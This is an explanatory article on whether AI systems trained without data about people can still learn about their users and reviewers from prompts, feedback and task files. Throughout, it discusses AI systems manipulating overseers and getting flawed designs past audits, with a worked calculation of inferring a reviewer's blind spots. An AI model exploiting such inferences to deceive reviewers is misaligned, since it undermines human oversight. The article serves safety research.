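# What AI Systems Learn About People from Prompts, Feedback and Task Materials

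## Domain-restricted AI and the information it receives in use

A domain-restricted AI is an AI system trained only on material from a limited field, such as mathematics or physics, with information about people deliberately left out. Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm, have proposed building such systems. They hope that a system with no knowledge of people will be bad at deceiving them, and that its work will be easier for people to check. But using any system requires giving it input. Users write instructions, accept or reject its output, and share files that other people made, all of which may carry information about the people who produced it. If a capable system can use this material to reconstruct what its developers kept out of training, the proposal loses much of its purpose.

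A human model is any internal representation that helps a system predict what people want, believe, approve of or do. Leakage happens when a system receives information about people that it was meant not to have.

Narrow scientific systems already exist. *Building an AI Polymath* (2026), an essay in the journal *Dædalus*, credits specialised models such as AlphaFold with deep knowledge of their domains. AlphaFold takes in a protein's sequence and predicts its shape, and users don't discuss the result with it. The safety proposal concerns a more general system that could work on many engineering or science problems, and that people would direct and correct as they would an assistant.

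### Why build an AI without human models

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, then at the AI company DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, made the case in a 2019 essay, *Thoughts on Human Models*. Most safety research at the time took the opposite approach. Because human values are hard to write down, researchers were designing systems to learn them from what people say, choose and approve of. But people can approve of a plan that they would reject with more time or better information. A human model, as the essay uses the term, captures what looks good to people, such as a program that accurately predicts whether they would say yes or no to the description of an outcome.

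Suppose a developer wants a very capable AI to design the mass transit system for a new city, but nobody is sure that the AI is safe. The developer first runs it in isolation on data from an invented city, then on a stranger invented city, and people review the results. The designs seem reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. According to Kumar and Garrabrant, whether the developer should go ahead with the real city depends on whether the AI has a human model. If it doesn't, a design that looks good probably is good. But an AI with a human model may have fitted the design to its reviewers, who should expect to be fooled if a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good design.

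Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are good. Now suppose the AI uses a model of the reviewers to make its bad designs look better, and reviewers approve 90% of those too. Then only half of the approved designs are good, the same share as without review.

*Thoughts on Human Models* expresses the worry in terms of mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the initial uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning Y. When an AI uses a human model, its outputs share more information with the judgement of the people who audit them, so the audit is less independent. Mutual information is a blunt measure of this problem because it also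 counts the harmless overlap that comes from quality, whereas only the overlap that quality doesn't explain is harmful. Good designs tend to win approval, so even a merely competent system's outputs share information with its reviewers' verdicts.

Leaving out human models does not fully solve the problem. When reviewers catch a flaw, developers repair the system and try again, so after enough rounds the remaining flaws may be ones the reviewers cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker because it acts only between versions, while an AI with a human model can fit its output to the reviewers on every run. They compare such an AI to a student who studies past tests and neglects the material. As the student's score rises, it becomes a less accurate measure of what the student has learned.

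Their other main reason is that a good psychological model of people would help an AI with faulty goals do harm. Such a system might try to break into secure computers, hide its activity or manipulate its operators, all of which is easier if it can predict what mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. They write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". They also give further reasons, including that detailed models of people might themselves be capable of suffering. They say that none of their arguments is meant to be decisive, and all of them rest on intuition and analogy rather than experiments.

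Garrabrant later changed his account of what "close" means. In a conversation with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), he focuses on what an overseer can tell apart by looking inside a system. He thinks that with twenty years of hard work, overseers might learn to distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but he sees no hope of their distinguishing honest reasoning about people from the manipulative kind. A rule against all reasoning about people would at least give overseers a boundary they could enforce. On this version of the argument, leakage is harmful because ordinary use may force some reasoning about people into the system and blur that boundary.

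Shah was more hopeful about oversight and less hopeful about the proposal. He mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than people, with no knowledge of them, could not successfully betray them, but he did not accept this for far more capable systems. A system with goals of its own may seek resources, which gives it a reason to study the outside world, including people, and it might learn about them very quickly.

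Current systems give some support to the worry about manipulation. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, concludes from work in the behavioural and social sciences that current AI can predict human behaviour and can exploit what it learns about belief and judgement to persuade people. Those systems have a great deal of knowledge about people, so the evidence doesn't show how little knowledge would be enough.

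### STEM AI and its neighbours

The best-known version of the proposal is called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes training a model purely on abstract problems from these fields, while using transparency tools, which inspect a model's internals, to make sure its reasoning stays within them. Hubinger cites Kumar and Garrabrant for the motive and expects the same benefit, that the model will be much less able to trick people.

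He acknowledges that the best STEM AIs would probably still pursue goals that set them against people if pushed to the limit. He also notes that a model limited to considering its own field could create another model without that limit, and that confining the system to technical problems might make it far less useful.

STEM AI combines inspection with data curation, which means choosing or filtering training data so that a model does not learn certain things. Curation ends when training ends, but inspection can continue for as long as people use the system. An argument against curation alone is therefore not enough to reject the combination.

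Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a related design called a behaviorist genie, which could model people only through a restricted class of models, much as behaviourist psychologists once declined to discuss what went on inside a person's head. Many safety proposals don't include this kind of restriction. LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, for instance, presents a predictive model that should explain everything observed, from the motion of particles to human behaviour. The model is meant to have knowledge of people, and its safety is supposed to come from having no desires.

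### Training, weights and context

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. It turns its input into numbers and computes an output from them using its weights, adjustable numbers that run into the billions in large models. Training sets the weights. Usually, a program feeds the model an example, measures the error in the output, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The model's skills come from regularities in the training material and are not programmed by hand, so the obvious first step for a developer who wants a model without knowledge of some subject is to keep that subject out of the material.

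A model's weights normally stay fixed once people start to use it, but its context varies. The context is everything the model receives as input while in use, including instructions, earlier messages, feedback, files and stored notes. Information in the context can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a capable model given three worked examples in a notation that appeared nowhere in its training may handle a fourth correctly, but it loses this skill when the context is cleared. Data curation cannot directly control in-context learning, because the context arrives after the training data has been filtered.

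How much a model can infer from its context depends on what it learned in training, which affects how to interpret nearly all the evidence on this subject. A chatbot trained on ordinary human text has learned a great deal about people. If a user misuses a technical term, the chatbot can connect the mistake with the many beginners in its training data. A domain-restricted AI lacks that knowledge. It would have to learn regularities about people from the context itself, perhaps from a few dozen messages, using whatever general skill at finding patterns it gained from training on physics. Experiments on ordinary models are therefore a better guide to what information an input contains than to what a domain-restricted AI could extract from it.

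### What an engineering assistant receives

Suppose developers train an engineering assistant without text about people. They give it the equations of mechanics, tables of materials, simulations of loaded structures, and a limited technical vocabulary so that it can follow instructions. Even the vocabulary departs from the restriction, since people chose the words. A structural engineer now uses the assistant to design a footbridge.

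Her prompt, the instruction she types, specifies a span of 30 metres, a budget and a low parapet so that walkers can see the river. These details give the assistant evidence that bridges have walkers, that walkers like views and that this client has limited money. Her phrasing may also reflect her experience, her first language or haste.

When a user rejects a design for a slender arch and accepts one for a heavier beam, she is giving outcome feedback, which judges only the result. If she adds that the assistant should have checked for vibration before it compared costs, she is giving process feedback, which also judges how the system reached the result. Feedback given during a session is part of the model's context. Developers may also collect it and later train the model on it, which changes the model's weights and so lets the feedback have an effect after the session ends.

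All of this accumulates in the conversation history. One rejected arch could have many explanations, but after a dozen exchanges it may be clear that she always asks for deflection figures and has never questioned a cost estimate. If the assistant stores notes between sessions, the record can cover months.

Finally, she uploads the drawings of an older bridge nearby, which a colleague made years ago. The drawings are a task artifact, a file or record that people produced and the model works on. Other examples are code, datasets and game records. The drawings contain the colleague's safety margins, his way of naming layers and a mistake he corrected halfway through. He has never used the assistant, so it received any information about him without his involvement.

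### The claim in four steps

The case against relying on data curation is a chain:

1. The inputs depend on facts about people.
2. A model can extract those facts.
3. What it extracts helps it predict or influence people beyond the task.
4. Data curation does not prevent this.

There is little disagreement about Step 1. It requires only that the mutual information between an input and some fact about a person be greater than zero, and Kumar and Garrabrant grant that even abstract tasks leak a little information. Step 2 requires more, because a correlation can exist that no practical system can find. The colleague's drawings may depend slightly on his age, but the assistant may still have no way to infer his age from them.

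Most of the danger is in step 3. An assistant that has learned of the engineer's interest in deflection figures has a human model by the definition above, but it might use that model only to print deflection figures. The proposal is at risk only if the information also helps the assistant do something else, such as get a flawed design past her or predict whether she would ignore a warning.

Step 4 could mean that curation cannot eliminate leakage or, more strongly, that curation makes no worthwhile difference. Evidence for the first claim does little to support the second, since a developer could be quite content with an assistant that infers a user's favourite units and nothing more. Experiments on ordinary chatbots cannot test this step directly, because their developers did not filter information about people out of the training data. A direct test needs a model whose developers did leave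 something out of its training.

### Three grades of human model

In his conversation with Garrabrant, Shah complained that a yes-or-no question about whether a system models humans leads people to say wrong things, and he proposed a scale from 0 to 10 instead. The four-step claim needs only three grades on such a scale.

The lowest level consists of facts about one user, for example that the engineer works in metric units, knows structures well and prefers steel. Together, such facts form a simple user model, which is a human model of the particular person using a system. A few messages might be enough to build one. The model mostly makes the assistant more helpful, and on its own it does little to weaken an audit.

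The next model estimates the chance that one particular reviewer will approve a given design. Building it probably takes verdicts on many designs. It closely resembles the yes-or-no approval model that Kumar and Garrabrant gave as their example, but is limited to a single person, and it is enough to spoil the audit in the transit case. It needs no concept of vanity, fatigue or even a person. The assistant could model the engineer as it would an instrument, by fitting a response curve, and training on physics might prepare it rather well for that kind of problem.

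General knowledge of human psychology is the highest grade. It covers how people weigh risks, form beliefs and respond to pressure, and it applies to people the system has never dealt with. The argument about manipulation is mainly about this kind of knowledge, which seems much harder to acquire by accident. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models built specifically to predict what people do in laboratory tasks, trained on a public dataset of individual responses from many published psychology experiments. The range of experiments in the dataset limits the models' usefulness, and whether they extrapolate reliably to more extreme outcomes remains untested. One engineer's opinions of footbridges provide far less to learn from, but this is less reassuring if the same assistant serves thousands of engineers and its developers train it on all of their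 feedback together.

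## Theoretical arguments that prompts and feedback reveal people

The claim that a system's inputs depend on facts about people is the easiest of the four steps to defend. *Thoughts on Human Models* defends it even for tasks that seem to have nothing to do with people. A transit system carries human passengers, so it is hard to specify one without describing them. Even a collection of puzzles contains information about its designers, especially if they tuned the puzzles to help with some more obviously human problem.

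A developer might, for example, give an AI ten thousand abstract puzzles about finding routes through networks of points and lines. The word "train" does not appear in them, but most of the networks fit on a flat page with few crossing lines, a handful of points have far more connections than the rest, and the solver loses marks for routes with many changes. Anyone who has used an underground railway can guess that the developer has one in mind. A system that has never encountered passengers could not guess this, but it could notice that these networks are an unusual sample of all possible networks and that something must have selected them.

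### Inferring preferences from a room

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) worked out how a system could infer people's preferences from such a selection. They start by observing that people have usually been acting in an environment before a robot arrives, and have already arranged it to suit themselves.

In the paper's main example, a robot stands in a room with a vase. Its operator, Alice, tells it to go to the purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase. A robot that follows the instruction literally takes the shortest path and knocks the vase over. But Alice has been walking around this room for some time and the vase is still whole. If she did not care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, and if she wanted it broken, she would certainly have done so. The robot can therefore infer that she wants the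 vase intact. It cannot infer whether she likes carpets, because the room would look the same either way.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, does this with probabilities. It considers different descriptions of Alice's preferences, each written θ. For each one, it finds the probability of the room's present state, s₀, by adding up the probabilities of all the histories that could have produced it:

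p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), summed over every history that ends in s₀

The algorithm then looks for the θ that best explains the room. To find the probability of a history, it assumes Alice is noisily rational, which means that she nearly always takes an action that is much better by her own standards and chooses almost at random when the options are about equally good.

The evidence can accumulate quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless Alice has a 30% chance of breaking the vase each time she crosses the room, and a careful Alice has a 1% chance. The chance that the vase survives ten crossings is about 3% (0.7¹⁰) if she is careless and about 90% (0.99¹⁰) if she is careful. An intact vase is therefore about 32 times as likely if she is careful, and about 1,000 times as likely after twenty crossings.

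Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in their simulations. When the algorithm assumed that Alice had been acting for longer, it still tended to infer correctly what the robot should avoid, because the vase had survived more opportunities for an accident. But the same assumption made it worse at inferring what she wanted the robot to do. Two apples in a basket suggest that she is interested in apples if she has had time for only a few actions, but that she doesn't care much about them if she has had time for a hundred.

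The simulations used small grid worlds. With the inferred preferences, the robot avoided the vase, harvested apples without being told to, and put a fresh battery in a toy train to keep it running. In the battery case, one battery was gone and the train still worked. The algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted a working train and that she disliked batteries, because the evidence could hardly distinguish the two. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the algorithm inferred almost nothing about it, given her starting position, and the robot broke it. Shah and colleagues give a larger example of the same limit. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but the algorithm would not infer this preference because the oxygen isn't there as a result of anything people did.

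An environment therefore reveals people's preferences only where they could have made it differently. The footbridge drawings in the earlier example are evidence about the colleague where he chose the safety margins, and about the people who wrote the building code where it left him no choice.

These results apply to a domain-restricted AI better than most results do, because the algorithm learned nothing from human text. But the researchers gave it a complete account of how the room works and a list of features to watch, which included broken vases. They call these assumptions unrealistic but necessary, because without knowing how the environment behaves, it is hard to tell which of its features people created. An AI trained on physics and engineering would be well equipped to make that distinction, but it might have more trouble working out which features matter to people.

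*Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) describes a version that learns the features itself. It also learns to run events backwards, using data from a simulated robot that moved at random, with no human input. Given a single snapshot of a cheetah-like robot balancing on its front leg, the new version learned to balance in roughly the same way, although its head sometimes touched the ground. The snapshot included the speeds of the joints, which made the task easier. The experiment shows that the inference works without human data, but it doesn't show how well it would work on people, because the algorithm recovered the preferences of another computer program.

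### How much a reviewer's decisions reveal

A reviewer's verdict is also an action, so a system can use it as evidence about the reviewer in much the same way. Suppose an assistant's reviewer is one of two types. One type checks the calculations and accepts a neat but flawed design with probability 0.2. The other judges by presentation and accepts it with probability 0.8. Nine in ten reviewers check, so the odds that this one judges by presentation start at 1 to 9.

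The reviewer accepts a neat but flawed design. A reviewer who judges by presentation is four times as likely to do this as one who doesn't (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so the odds that this reviewer judges by presentation rise to 4 to 9. A second acceptance raises them to 16 to 9, and a third to 64 to 9, a probability of about 88%. The probability that the reviewer will accept the next such design rises from 26% before the first decision to 73% after the third. The assistant now has a crude version of the model that would spoil an audit, one that predicts what this particular reviewer will approve.

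The calculation assumes that the assistant knows its designs are flawed, that the reviewer's decisions are independent once her type is fixed, and that the assistant starts with both types and their acceptance rates in mind. A domain-restricted AI is least likely to satisfy the last assumption.

Mutual information measures how much one decision reveals on average. If the two types are equally likely, the assistant starts with one bit of uncertainty about the reviewer's type. Either verdict leaves it 80% sure of the type, which is 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so one decision reveals about 0.28 bits. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, one decision reveals only about 0.10 bits, partly because there is less uncertainty to remove.

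The format of the feedback also limits how much it can reveal about the reviewer. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so a hundred verdicts can reveal at most a hundred bits about the reviewer. Free text can reveal far more. A developer can therefore limit leakage by restricting the format, without knowing how the system works inside.

### The data processing inequality

Once the input has arrived, a more general bound applies. Let P stand for some fact about a person, C for the context that the person produces, and Z for anything that a system computes from the context, such as an internal representation or a reply. If Z depends on P only through C, then:

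I(P;Z) ≤ I(P;C)

By the data processing inequality, computation can lose information about a person or put it into a more useful form, but it cannot create any. If a hundred verdicts contain 20 bits about a reviewer, even an extremely intelligent system cannot get 21 bits out of them.

The inequality is easy to misapply, because a system's output also depends on its weights, W, and background knowledge can make a message more informative. For example, suppose someone encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message and uses the key only once. Neither the encrypted text nor the key alone carries any information about the message, but together they reveal all of it.

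General knowledge of people may help a system learn about a particular person from what they write, as when a chatbot recognises a misused term as a beginner's mistake. The most the system can learn about the person from the context is therefore I(P;C|W), the information that the context carries about the person given what the system already knows. This limit can be lower for a domain-restricted AI than for a chatbot that receives the same message. Data curation can reduce what a system learns from its context without changing the context.

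The inequality gives only an upper limit, and a system may learn far less than it allows. For example, most practical encryption uses short keys, so a long encrypted text may in principle contain enough information to identify the message, but no known method could recover it in a reasonable time. The number of bits also does not measure how dangerous the information is. If a system were trying to get a flawed design past a reviewer, one bit about whether she checks calculations would help it more than 20 bits about where she lives.

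Garrabrant had similar reservations. Bensinger published Garrabrant's conversation with Shah, and in the discussion that followed, Donald Hobson suggested measuring mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts about the universe, so that ordinary shared knowledge of the world wouldn't count as knowledge of people. Garrabrant said he had never meant plain mutual information to be the test of whether a system models humans. He thought the right concept might be something like "logical mutual information", which nobody had yet invented.

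### Feedback on results and feedback on reasoning

The main argument about which kinds of feedback reveal the most comes from the same conversation. Shah began by claiming that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, not on the source of its feedback, so a system that solves physics problems would learn little about people even if people trained it. Garrabrant objected that some training methods have people oversee how the system reasons, and that this oversight would bring in much of the richness of being human even if the task were only to solve differential equations.

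Shah accepted this and restated it as a difference between outcome feedback and process feedback. Outcome feedback can be nearly independent of people. If an assistant predicts that a beam will sag by 12 millimetres, a measurement can settle whether it is right, and the result hardly depends on who takes it. Process feedback depends more on people because there seems to be no correct, human-independent standard for how to reason about a problem. When the engineer says that the assistant should have checked for vibration before comparing costs, she reveals her own priorities and training as well as a fact about bridges.

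Shah guessed that process feedback would multiply the amount of human information by ten in physics, but said he had made up the number. He guessed that it would add about 1% in sales or marketing, because those tasks are already full of information about people. Process feedback could still carry the same amount in both fields. If outcome feedback carries 10 units in physics and 9,000 in sales, another 90 units would multiply the first by ten and increase the second by 1%. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the guesses show only the direction of the effect.

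Garrabrant agreed that process feedback adds very little information in sales, but he still felt that it brings a system somewhat closer to manipulation. A reviewer's comments on reasoning partly reveal what she finds convincing, and measuring feedback in bits does not distinguish that information from the rest.

If a developer gave only outcome feedback, or replaced the human reviewer with an automatic test of the results, the system would have to find its own way of reasoning. Garrabrant compared this to running an evolution and acknowledged that the result might work in an alien way that is hard to understand. Process feedback leaks more information about people, but it also gives them some control over how a system reaches its answers. Shah thought the benefits of oversight would outweigh the leakage, and also doubted that a system without models of humans could do many useful tasks.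 Hobson pointed out that people would leak information through side channels even if they only solved equations. Garrabrant conceded this in theory but hoped that a system could produce something valuable before the leakage mattered.

Their conversation was about feedback in training, but the same comments typed during a session contain the same information.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

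In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) give a mathematical account of what a system needs in order to interpret and use the information in its context. They assume that every training document has a hidden "concept" that governs what tends to follow what. In short biographies, for example, the name usually comes first, then the nationality, then the occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier words.

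It can use the same skill on a prompt. Given the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by the unfinished statement "Marie Curie was", a model should predict "Polish". The prompt doesn't look like an ordinary biography, since three people follow one another without explanation, but the biography concept still explains it better than the alternatives. In symbols:

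p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt), summed over the concepts

By Bayes' rule, the second factor is proportional to p(prompt | concept) × p(concept), or how likely the prompt is given the concept, multiplied by how common the concept was in training. Each new example changes the odds between two concepts, just as each acceptance changed the odds between the two types of reviewer.

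Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction approaches the best possible one as the number of examples in the prompt grows, provided that each example helps distinguish the right concept from the others more than the unnatural jumps between examples obscure it. They also prove that longer examples help, because both the inputs and the answers provide evidence about the concept. For an engineering assistant, this means that the wording and detail of a request can be informative before anyone judges the result.

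The proof also requires the prompt's concept to belong to the family of concepts the model learned in training. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however much evidence favours it. If an assistant learned no concept resembling "this reviewer judges by presentation", no number of acceptances can raise the probability of that concept.

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data. They defined five concepts, each a set of probabilities for moving between hidden states, and used them to generate 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens, the small units of text a model processes. They then trained small transformers, the type of network most current language models use, and some networks of an older design. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. But a transformer trained on only one concept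 did not improve with more examples, and one trained on all five failed when the prompts came from new, random concepts.

None of these networks had seen any human text, which makes the experiment more relevant to domain-restricted AI than experiments on chatbots are. But the networks were tiny, and the new concepts were not designed to be related to the old ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unseen concepts by recombining parts of those it knows. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports research in which transformers extended what they had learned to classes of function they had not been trained on. How far this ability goes has to be tested by experiment.

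Researchers also disagree about whether real models follow Bayes' rule. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply prior probabilities, cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which requires that a Bayesian learner's forecasts not drift, on average, as it adds its own predictions to the data. In the artificial-data experiment, reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10–40%. Bayes' rule therefore describes these systems only approximately. But even a learner that doesn't follow the rule must prefer some patterns over others to predict the next verdict, because past verdicts are compatible with any next one.

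### Whether general ideas of goals and agents are enough

A domain-restricted AI might not need a hypothesis specific to humans to infer a person's preferences. The algorithm that inferred Alice's preferences assumed only that she was an agent, something that tends to choose what it values. It had no concept of habit, vanity or fatigue. In its model, the probability that she takes an action rises exponentially with the action's value to her. Physicists use a formula of the same form, the Boltzmann distribution, to relate a state's energy to the probability of finding a particle in it, so a system trained on physics would already have the mathematics. If its training also included control engineering or games, it would have learned about systems that pursue goals, such as a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees or a game program that chooses moves that help it win.

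Considering a wide range of general hypotheses need not slow learning much. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes a bound on an ideal learner's error that is proportional to log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in the mixture and τ is the length of the context. If N rises from a thousand to a million, the learner needs only twice as much context for the same bound. The result assumes that one of the components fits, so it supports having a broad range of hypotheses but doesn't show that the range would include ones that fit people.

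In the discussion published by Bensinger, one participant suggested to Garrabrant that an AI that reasons about agents in general might attack any agent running it, even if it didn't know that people had built it. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents in general already scary, though less so than reasoning about people. He was unsure whether a very powerful system could do without such reasoning, and thought many plans would fail if it couldn't. Shah said that a developer who wanted to exclude the kinds of reasoning useful for betrayal should probably exclude general agency too. That would be much stricter than leaving out text about people, and could rule out game theory and parts of control engineering.

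Still, a general idea of agency leaves out much of what makes a person easy to mislead. In the model of Alice, mistakes are random and become rare when the stakes are high. People also make systematic mistakes, such as trusting a calculation because it is well laid out. An assistant whose model of people covers only noisily rational agents would take three acceptances as evidence that the reviewer wants such designs, or perhaps that the specification tolerates the flaw, and could not tell that she had made a mistake.

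The assistant might behave in much the same way whether it believes that the reviewer likes neat designs or that neatness fools her, since either belief gives it a reason to make the next design neat. General ideas of goals and agents could therefore be enough for it to learn what one reviewer will accept, but they are less helpful for learning about human psychology in general.

### Hidden facts as a safeguard

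In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers whether hiding information about people could prevent a training failure. A model trained to answer questions can do well by answering honestly, but also by predicting what a person would say, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy. If prediction is easier to learn, training may produce a model that repeats human errors even when it has better information.

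A model could learn the instrumental policy by reusing a model of people that it already has. Christiano agrees that this would be impossible if the model had no information about people, but he thinks the environment will inevitably leak some, because the things people make reveal how they reason and which concepts they find natural. A library of engineering code, for example, shows which quantities its programmers thought worth naming. This knowledge helps a model predict human answers but may not help it answer honestly, so training could favour something between the two policies. Christiano says moderate leakage might be fine but would make him quite uncomfortable.

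A model could also learn to translate its own picture of the world into people's picture and answer based on that. For example, a model might detect from other data that a sensor on a bridge is broken, while the people who write the training answers trust the sensor. The model could learn what they believe from their answers. Christiano doesn't think hiding information can prevent this, because the answers themselves contain enough information to infer how people see the world.

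This second argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how thoroughly the developer filtered the other training data, but it covers fewer systems, only those trained on answers that people supply or judge. A model trained only on whether a program accepts its mathematical proofs has no human answers to learn from, although somebody still chose which theorems to prove.

Christiano objects more broadly that the approach relies on "security through obscurity", a computer security term for protecting a system by keeping its design secret, which fails once an attacker works out the design. Here, safety would depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from AI systems that keep getting better at inference. Christiano is more comfortable with defences that resemble a secret key or that give the defender more computing power than the attacker. He prefers methods that would work even if the AI had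 a good model of people. He concedes that hiding information would defeat the specific arguments he had recently made for why the problem is hard, and says he might return to the idea if everything else failed.

His objection is about a trend, so it applies more strongly to very capable future systems than to a modest engineering assistant. Curation could still be one safeguard among several, because a secret that delays an attacker has some value as long as the developer can tell when it is no longer secret.

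The discussion under Christiano's post explains why this would be hard to tell. An obvious method is to train a second program, an adversary, to extract facts about people from the model's internal states, and then to train the model until the adversary fails. This works only if the adversary doesn't already know the facts, because otherwise its correct answers are no evidence of what the model knows. Even an adversary that starts out ignorant could learn the facts from being trained to answer questions about people, rather than from the model. Limiting the adversary's training time or computing power would reduce this problem, but a more capable model might then disguise its knowledge so well that the adversary misses it. Another commenter suggested looking for designs in which an AI forgets a given fact no matter how often people repeat it.

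Mutual information does not solve the problem of measuring what a model has learned about human nature, because it requires a quantity that could have turned out differently. A developer would have to repeat the training in many worlds where people were different. Facts about individual users are much easier to test, since users do differ. A developer could collect prompts from a thousand engineers, keep secret which of them check calculations, and see whether an adversary can recover the answer from the model's internal states. This test cannot detect whether the model has learned a trait that all thousand engineers share, because there would be nothing to keep secret.

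## Experiments in which knowledge removed from training is supplied in the prompt

The most direct way to test whether data curation prevents leakage is to train a model without some subject, put material on that subject in its context, and see what the model can do with it. Researchers have done this, or something close to it, with a branch of biology, French, and everything printed after 1930. None of these experiments withheld knowledge about people, so they can only suggest what would happen if one did. Their tasks also varied greatly in difficulty. Finding a fact in a passage is much easier than working out a rule from examples, and both are easier than acquiring a new skill.

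### Finding an answer in a passage

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance* to test whether filtering the training data could keep knowledge of a hazardous part of biology out of them. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The baseline trained on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. The models were otherwise identical, so any systematic difference between them should come from the filter.

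The filter had to use little computing power, because the main dataset contained about 410 million documents. A program compared each document with a list of some 6,000 specialist terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two terms and were kept without further checks. The stricter version of the filter removed the rest, about 35 million documents in the main dataset. The milder version did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. In the last 50 billion, a phase with more scientific text, it ran a small classifier on the documents with two or more terms and kept those classified as harmless. This reduced the share of documents removed in that phase from about 9% to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

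EleutherAI, a research group that worked on the project, lists the scores on *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the public download page for the baseline model. The first two columns below show scores for knowledge of the filtered topic, and the third shows scores on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

| Model | Filtered topic, multiple choice | Filtered topic, completion | General knowledge |
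|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Stricter filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

The completion test measures the probability a model assigns to each possible answer separately, without showing it the options together. The filtered models scored close to chance on this test but well above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because they could still compare the options and eliminate some. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original question set. They dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained. A developer trying to show that a model has no knowledge about people would face the same difficulty, since a badly made test can make a model without that knowledge appear to have it.

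O'Brien and colleagues trained the baseline model only until it passed 50% on the public version of the test, so it was not an expert either. The filter therefore removed fairly little knowledge, and the experiment cannot show how a model would perform without knowledge of a subject that ordinary models know a lot about, such as people.

To test how the models use context, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of papers on the filtered topic and had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write multiple-choice questions from them. They asked for questions that experts could answer unaided and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models saw only the question in the closed-book form of the test, and both the question and the abstract in the open-book form.

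According to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's own summary of the work, the filtered model did little better than guessing on the closed-book form and scored slightly below the baseline on the open-book form. EleutherAI suggests that the best performance may need both the passage and some background knowledge.

This is good evidence that filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. But the open-book form mainly tests reading. The abstract contained the answer, without any misleading or conflicting passages, so a model could find the answer even if it lacked the background knowledge to apply the abstract to other problems. The filtered models also read English about as well as the baseline did, and their training included plenty of other science.

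For the footbridge assistant, the closest equivalent would be a file that states a fact about someone outright, such as an office handbook telling junior engineers that a particular reviewer has ten minutes for each drawing and rarely opens the appendices. An assistant that could parse that statement could answer a question about the reviewer's habits without knowing anything else about people. It might not recognize that a flaw in an appendix would probably go unnoticed, because this takes a further inference that the open-book test did not require.

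O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps control of its model could take advantage of their result by storing sensitive knowledge in a separate database and connecting it only for trusted users. This would work for knowledge that somebody has to look up. But a user's own requests contain evidence about her, so a developer cannot keep that evidence from the assistant without restricting what she can send.

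### Rebuilding a concept from its parts

A year earlier, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had argued on general grounds in *UnUnlearning* that supplying knowledge in context could undo unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model that has already trained on it. At best, unlearning produces a model indistinguishable from one that never saw the material, so any problem that remains after perfect unlearning must also remain after data curation.

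They illustrate the problem with animals. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Its developer doesn't want it to reason about tigers, so they remove that concept perfectly. The model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", so it can reason about tigers again if a user defines one in the prompt. The developer could prevent this by removing "big" and "striped" as well, but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

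Shumailov and colleagues write the claim roughly as follows:

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

Here M is the original model, M̂ is the model without the forbidden knowledge, and X̂ is input that calls for that knowledge. With the right prompt, M̂ behaves like M on X̂. The paper calls this "ununlearning" and includes knowledge that a model never had in its definition. It reports no experiment that tests how closely the two models' behavior matches.

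The argument applies to knowledge about people only if the necessary parts remain after curation. Some clearly would. An assistant trained on physics could represent a reviewer's tendency to favor neat drawings as a measurement error, like that of a scale that reads high when warm. Embarrassment would be harder to define for it, because any definition would have to mention what a person believes others think of them, and mechanics contains nothing that corresponds to a belief about another's belief.

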